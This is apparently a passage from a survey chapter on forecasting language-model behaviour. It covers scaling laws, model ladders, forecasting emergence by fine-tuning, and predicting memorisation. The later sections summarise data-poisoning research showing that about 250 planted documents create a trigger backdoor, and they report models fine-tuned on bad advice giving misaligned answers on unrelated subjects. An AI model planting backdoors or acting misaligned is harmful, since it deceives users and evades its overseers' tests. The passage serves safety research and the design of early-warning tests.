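Here $E_{\text{val}}$ and $E_{\text{task}}$ are the lowest losses that a given training text allows, and $K$ and $\kappa$ are fitted constants. Models of different sizes trained on the same text lay on the same curve. Even replacing the transformer with Mamba, a design without attention, hardly moved it. Changing the training text moved it a great deal, as these three transformers with 417 million parameters show:

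| Training text | Average validation loss | Average task loss | Loss on MMLU | Loss on HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 | 3.02 |
| C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 | 2.95 |
| The Pile (uncopyrighted part) | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 | 3.26 |

The first two models have the same validation loss, but the one trained on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages, is far better at predicting answers to exam questions. The third has the lowest validation loss but does worse than the first on the tasks. For models of about this size, switching to Mamba changed the average task loss by at most 0.16.

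Validation loss measures how well a model predicts one particular collection of text, and models trained on different texts can reach the same loss while learning different things. The choice of validation text can therefore reverse a comparison between training texts. Lourie and colleagues found such a reversal on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. When the validation text was C4, models trained on the RedPajama collection seemed to reach good scores sooner than models trained on C4. When it was program code, the models trained on C4 seemed to reach them sooner.

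This is why Lourie and colleagues' 2026 method for small-scale experiments requires a fixed training text. Even with fixed text, a forecast of task loss is not enough to predict accuracy. On ARC Challenge, Mamba's task loss followed the curve closely, but its accuracy never rose above chance. The tests also consisted mainly of common-sense and knowledge questions. Two designs with similar benchmark averages performed differently on Allen-Zhu's retrieval test, which suggests that architecture can matter for abilities that such questions do not measure.

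### A ladder of small models

A second response is to forecast the task loss first and then convert it to accuracy. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this for two OLMo 2 models, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. Their "ladder" had 16 models, with four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each trained for four lengths of time. Training the ladder took less than 1% of the compute used for the two large models.

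For the exam questions in MMLU, the fitted formulas were

$$L=0.45+\frac{38.07}{p^{0.23}}+\frac{100.09}{d^{0.24}},\qquad \text{accuracy}=1.00-\frac{0.74}{1+e^{-4.83(L-0.62)}}$$

where $p$ and $d$ are parameters and training tokens, as before. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the first formula gives a task loss of $0.45+0.179+0.090\approx0.719$, and the second converts this to an accuracy of about 54%. The model really scored about 51.5%, and the team's own forecast, made with unrounded constants, was within 0.3 points of that. So rounding the constants to two decimal places is enough to move the forecast by almost three points.

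The forecasts were good on half of the tasks:

| Task | Error for the 7B model (points) | Error for the 13B model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Social IQa | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC Easy | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC Challenge | 10.4 | 11.1 |

Forecasts of accuracy made directly from size and data, without the intermediate loss, were off by more than 30 points on average. Using the loss on ordinary web text instead of task loss cut the errors on ARC Challenge to 0.9 and 2.5 points and lowered the average error over the eight tasks. Bhagia and colleagues still prefer task loss, because it did better on the two largest tests and should suit unfamiliar subjects. A developer has to choose a measure before seeing the large model's scores, and would not know which one will work for a new task.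 Another candidate is Koh and colleagues' rBridge, a weighted loss on worked solutions.

To identify unreliable forecasts in advance, the team measured how much task loss fluctuated over the last ten checkpoints of a 1.3-billion-parameter ladder model. Across ten tasks, this fluctuation correlated at .82 with the error in converting the 7-billion-parameter model's loss to accuracy. That result depends largely on one task, Winogrande, which had by far the most fluctuation and the largest error. Without it, the correlation is only about .33.

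The ladder also fails when small models cannot handle the format of the test. In the more common format, the prompt lists all the options and the model replies with a letter. Models below several billion parameters score at chance in this format, even when they assign sensible probabilities to the answers themselves. In the two large models, accuracy jumped on all tasks at once, at about step 70,000 and step 20,000 respectively. The team had to forecast the final scores from the large models' own checkpoints after the jump, using checkpoints up to about halfway through the smaller model's training run and a quarter of the way through the larger one's. The resulting MMLU forecasts were accurate to within half a point, but the models could already answer in this format by then.

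### Fine-tuning to find the point of emergence

A third response tries to forecast the jump while every available model still performs at chance. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found that fine-tuning a model on examples of a task makes the ability appear in weaker models than prompting does. With more fine-tuning examples, it appears in even weaker models. The method extrapolates this trend from many examples down to the handful that fit into a prompt.

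They define the point of emergence $E$ as the pretraining loss at which the score starts to rise above its floor $B$:

$$\text{score}=A\,\max(E-L,0)+B$$

$L$ is the model's pretraining loss and $A$ is how fast the score rises afterwards. The point of emergence depends on the number of fine-tuning examples $D$:

$$E(D)=k\,(\log D)^{\alpha}+C$$

They fine-tune many checkpoints on different amounts of data, fit all the constants together, and then set $D$ to the number of examples in the prompt. In this invented case, $k=0.05$, $\alpha=1$ and $C=1.70$:

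| Examples | Loss at which the ability appears |
|---|---|
| 5,000 (fine-tuning) | 2.13 |
| 500 (fine-tuning) | 2.01 |
| 5 (in the prompt) | 1.78 |

A developer whose best model has a loss of 1.90 would see the ability only after fine-tuning. The fitted curve predicts that a model with a loss below 1.78 will show it from a prompt alone.

Snell and colleagues tested this on checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. They fitted the curve to 3-billion-parameter checkpoints and used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models to find where each ability really appeared. A forecast was successful if it was within 0.1 nats of that loss, and all four were. The team then left out the better checkpoints to see how early a forecast could succeed. The first model with the ability had used this many times as much compute as the best model in the fit:

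| Task | Lead in compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

The margin of 0.1 nats is wide relative to the distance being forecast. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, the loss falls by about 0.08 nats between a 3-billion-parameter model trained with $10^{22}$ operations and a 7-billion-parameter model trained with 4.3 times as many. If OpenLLaMA behaves similarly, someone who guessed that the ability would appear just beyond the best available model might also have succeeded. In many cases the forecasts from the full set of checkpoints were off by much less than 0.1 nats, but a comparison with this guess would make the evidence stronger. On GSM8K, one forecast also failed between two that succeeded, so the leads are approximate.

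Snell and colleagues knew the right answers when they developed the method. Their only real forecast was for APPS, a set of hard programming problems that even the largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, almost never solved. They predicted that the ability to solve these problems would most likely appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. Checking this would require a larger model trained on the same data.

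The method could also be useful for choosing data. It correctly predicted that the second version of OpenLLaMA, trained on different text, would gain the ability to answer MMLU questions at a higher loss on C4 than the first. But this was a single comparison, and a random guess would have had a 50% chance of being right.

It is still unclear why fine-tuning moves the point of emergence. It may speed up a change that further pretraining would cause anyway, or bring out an ability the model already has. The second possibility matters to safety evaluators because a model that fails a dangerous task when prompted could then succeed after fine-tuning on a few hundred examples. Abilities that combine many skills, such as acting as an autonomous agent, may respond less well to fine-tuning on one task, and forecasts for them could be less accurate.

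### Predicting what a model will memorise

Language models sometimes repeat passages of their training text word for word, which is a problem if a passage contains personal information. Developers would like to know before an expensive training run whether the finished model will memorise particular passages. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) tests whether smaller Pythia models and early checkpoints of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model can predict what the fully trained 12-billion-parameter model memorises. Both take less compute than the full training run. The paper counts a passage as memorised if a model, given the first 32 tokens, reproduces the next 32 exactly.

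Precision is the share of passages memorised by the predictor that the large model also memorises. Recall is the share of passages memorised by the large model that the predictor has memorised too. The compute shares below are approximate:

| Predictor | Share of the 12B model's compute | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M model, finished | 0.6% | .956 | .197 |
| 1.4B model, finished | 12% | .926 | .554 |
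| 12B model, first checkpoint tested | 16% | .918 | .500 |
| 2.8B model, finished | 23% | .909 | .658 |
| 12B model, second checkpoint tested | 30% | .915 | .575 |
| 6.9B model, finished | 58% | .884 | .795 |
| 12B model, fourth checkpoint tested | 58% | .911 | .711 |

Recall matters most because missing a memorised record is worse than raising a false alarm. A false alarm, where the small model memorises a patient's record but the large one would not, leads the developer to remove the record unnecessarily or abandon a cheap run. After a miss, the developer has paid for a large model that can leak the record. Suppose the 12-billion-parameter model memorises 1,000 passages. The 70-million-parameter model would flag about 206 passages, correctly identifying 197 of the 1,000 and missing the other 803.

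An early draft of the paper reported much higher recall for partial runs because of an error in the analysis code. The corrected figures do not support the claim, still made in the 2026 position paper by Biderman and colleagues, that intermediate checkpoints are the better predictors. At 58% of the compute, the finished smaller model finds more of the memorised passages than the unfinished large one. The corrected paper calls partial runs "similarly ineffective" once the compute they use is taken into account. Larger unfinished models had an advantage only when the compute budget was below about 1% of the full run, where recall was poor anyway. Above about 10%, the smallest model that could use the whole budget predicted best.

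Biderman and colleagues suggest putting sensitive passages early in the training text, so that researchers can check after a partial run whether the model has memorised them. They based this on an earlier finding that a passage's position does not affect memorisation. According to the position paper, later work with better methods found that models are more likely to memorise text that appears late in training. Moving a passage earlier might therefore reduce the risk, but a test of the early position would be weak evidence of whether the model would memorise the passage if it came later.

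The position paper also notes that many apparent cases of memorisation after a single exposure are templates or frequent patterns that the model can reconstruct. These are probably easier to predict than a unique private record, so even the recall in the table may be too high for the passages that matter most. The paper lists predicting specific memorised passages as an open problem.

### Poisoned training data

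Harmful behaviour can also come from text that an attacker plants in the training data. Such text can create a backdoor, a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, so ordinary tests miss it. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

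Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption that an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, half of them on the usual 20 or so tokens per parameter. The attack used a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. It worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Someone who applied the smallest model's percentage to the largest would have expected an attack to need over 5,000 documents.

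The other 36 models came in the two smaller sizes and were trained on half or twice the usual amount of text. The extra clean text made little difference. Model size and data normally grow together, and larger models may learn more from each example, which could hide some dilution. These runs separate the two by varying the amount of data while keeping the model size the same.

"Near-constant" is a rough description. The team tried only 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, so the number needed could differ between model sizes by a factor of up to 2.5 without showing in the results. The backdoor was also simple. In separate experiments, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their percentage for two other behaviours: switching from English to German and, after fine-tuning, complying with harmful requests. But Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in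 pretraining survives realistic post-training, and the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened when they continued training the model on clean text. The result is therefore good evidence about what pretraining at these sizes can instil, but much weaker evidence about the risk in a released product.

### Misalignment from narrow fine-tuning

A model fine-tuned on bad advice about one subject can start to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. "Emergent" here refers to the unexpected spread, not to a threshold in model size.

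*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) fine-tuned models on medical, financial or sports advice and asked each model 168 questions outside its subject, eight times each. Between 27% and 35% of the answers were misaligned, depending on the fine-tuning subject. Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that this misalignment occurs in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters and appears abruptly during fine-tuning.

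If so, researchers can study its onset in models small enough to fine-tune many times. But a small model that becomes misaligned shows only that the effect is possible at that size. To forecast how strong it will be in a larger model, researchers would need to measure misalignment rates at several model sizes, using the same fine-tuning data and repeated seeds. They would also have to separate harmful answers from merely incompetent ones, which are more common in small models.

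The 2026 study also compared the probabilities of a fixed misaligned answer and a fixed aligned one before and after fine-tuning, which does not require the model to write anything. The misaligned answer became more likely relative to the aligned one in at least 49 of 50 pairs for each of the three models, and in nine of ten held-out validation pairs. A measure like this might detect a change before a model's own answers become visibly worse. However, the fixed answers came from the medical model, and the 50 pairs were selected from its outputs, so they may be less sensitive to other kinds of misalignment.

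### Testing a warning sign in advance

Such a measure would be a useful early warning if it changed reliably before the harmful behaviour appeared. Researchers have found many candidates, but nearly all of them after the fact. The progress measures for grokking used frequencies taken from the finished network, and the training maps for Pythia could not reliably predict a run's final accuracy until most of the run was complete. Biderman and colleagues observe in their position paper that researchers describe a trained model's behaviour in detail but rarely predict it beforehand.

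Warning signs seem more reliable in hindsight than they are. With enough measurements, one will probably change shortly before any given event, and a researcher who knows when the event happened can choose the measurement, smoothing and threshold that fit best.

Some genuine forecasts exist, such as OpenAI's of GPT-4's final loss and Wortsman and colleagues' of instability in a larger model. Both concerned quantities that change smoothly with size. A comparable test for a dangerous ability would need the following:

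1. The researchers define the ability and the score that counts as having it.
2. They fix the warning measure, its threshold and how often they will compute it, and publish all this before the test runs start.
3. They apply the measure to new runs, including some in which the ability never appears.
4. They record how much training remained after each warning, how many events they missed and how many warnings were false.
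5. They compare the results with a simple alternative, such as a warning based on the loss alone.

The runs without the ability are essential because false warnings can outnumber correct ones. Suppose the ability appears in 10 of 200 runs, and the measure gives a warning in 9 of those 10 but also in 10% of the other 190. Then 19 of its 28 warnings will be false. A developer who has to halt an expensive run after each warning may soon start ignoring them.

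Such a test also needs many runs in which the ability does appear. If a measure catches all 10 of 10 events, its true detection rate could still be as low as 74%, at the 95% confidence level. Establishing a rate of at least 90% would require catching 29 out of 29. That many runs are feasible only with small models or with fine-tuning, so emergent misalignment is a convenient first case.

A measure that passes on small models then has to work on larger ones, with its threshold either unchanged or adjusted by a rule the researchers fixed in advance. There may be only one run at the largest sizes, so a developer could test the measure on several abilities within that run. A missed warning would be strong evidence against the measure, but a few correct warnings would not show how often it fails.
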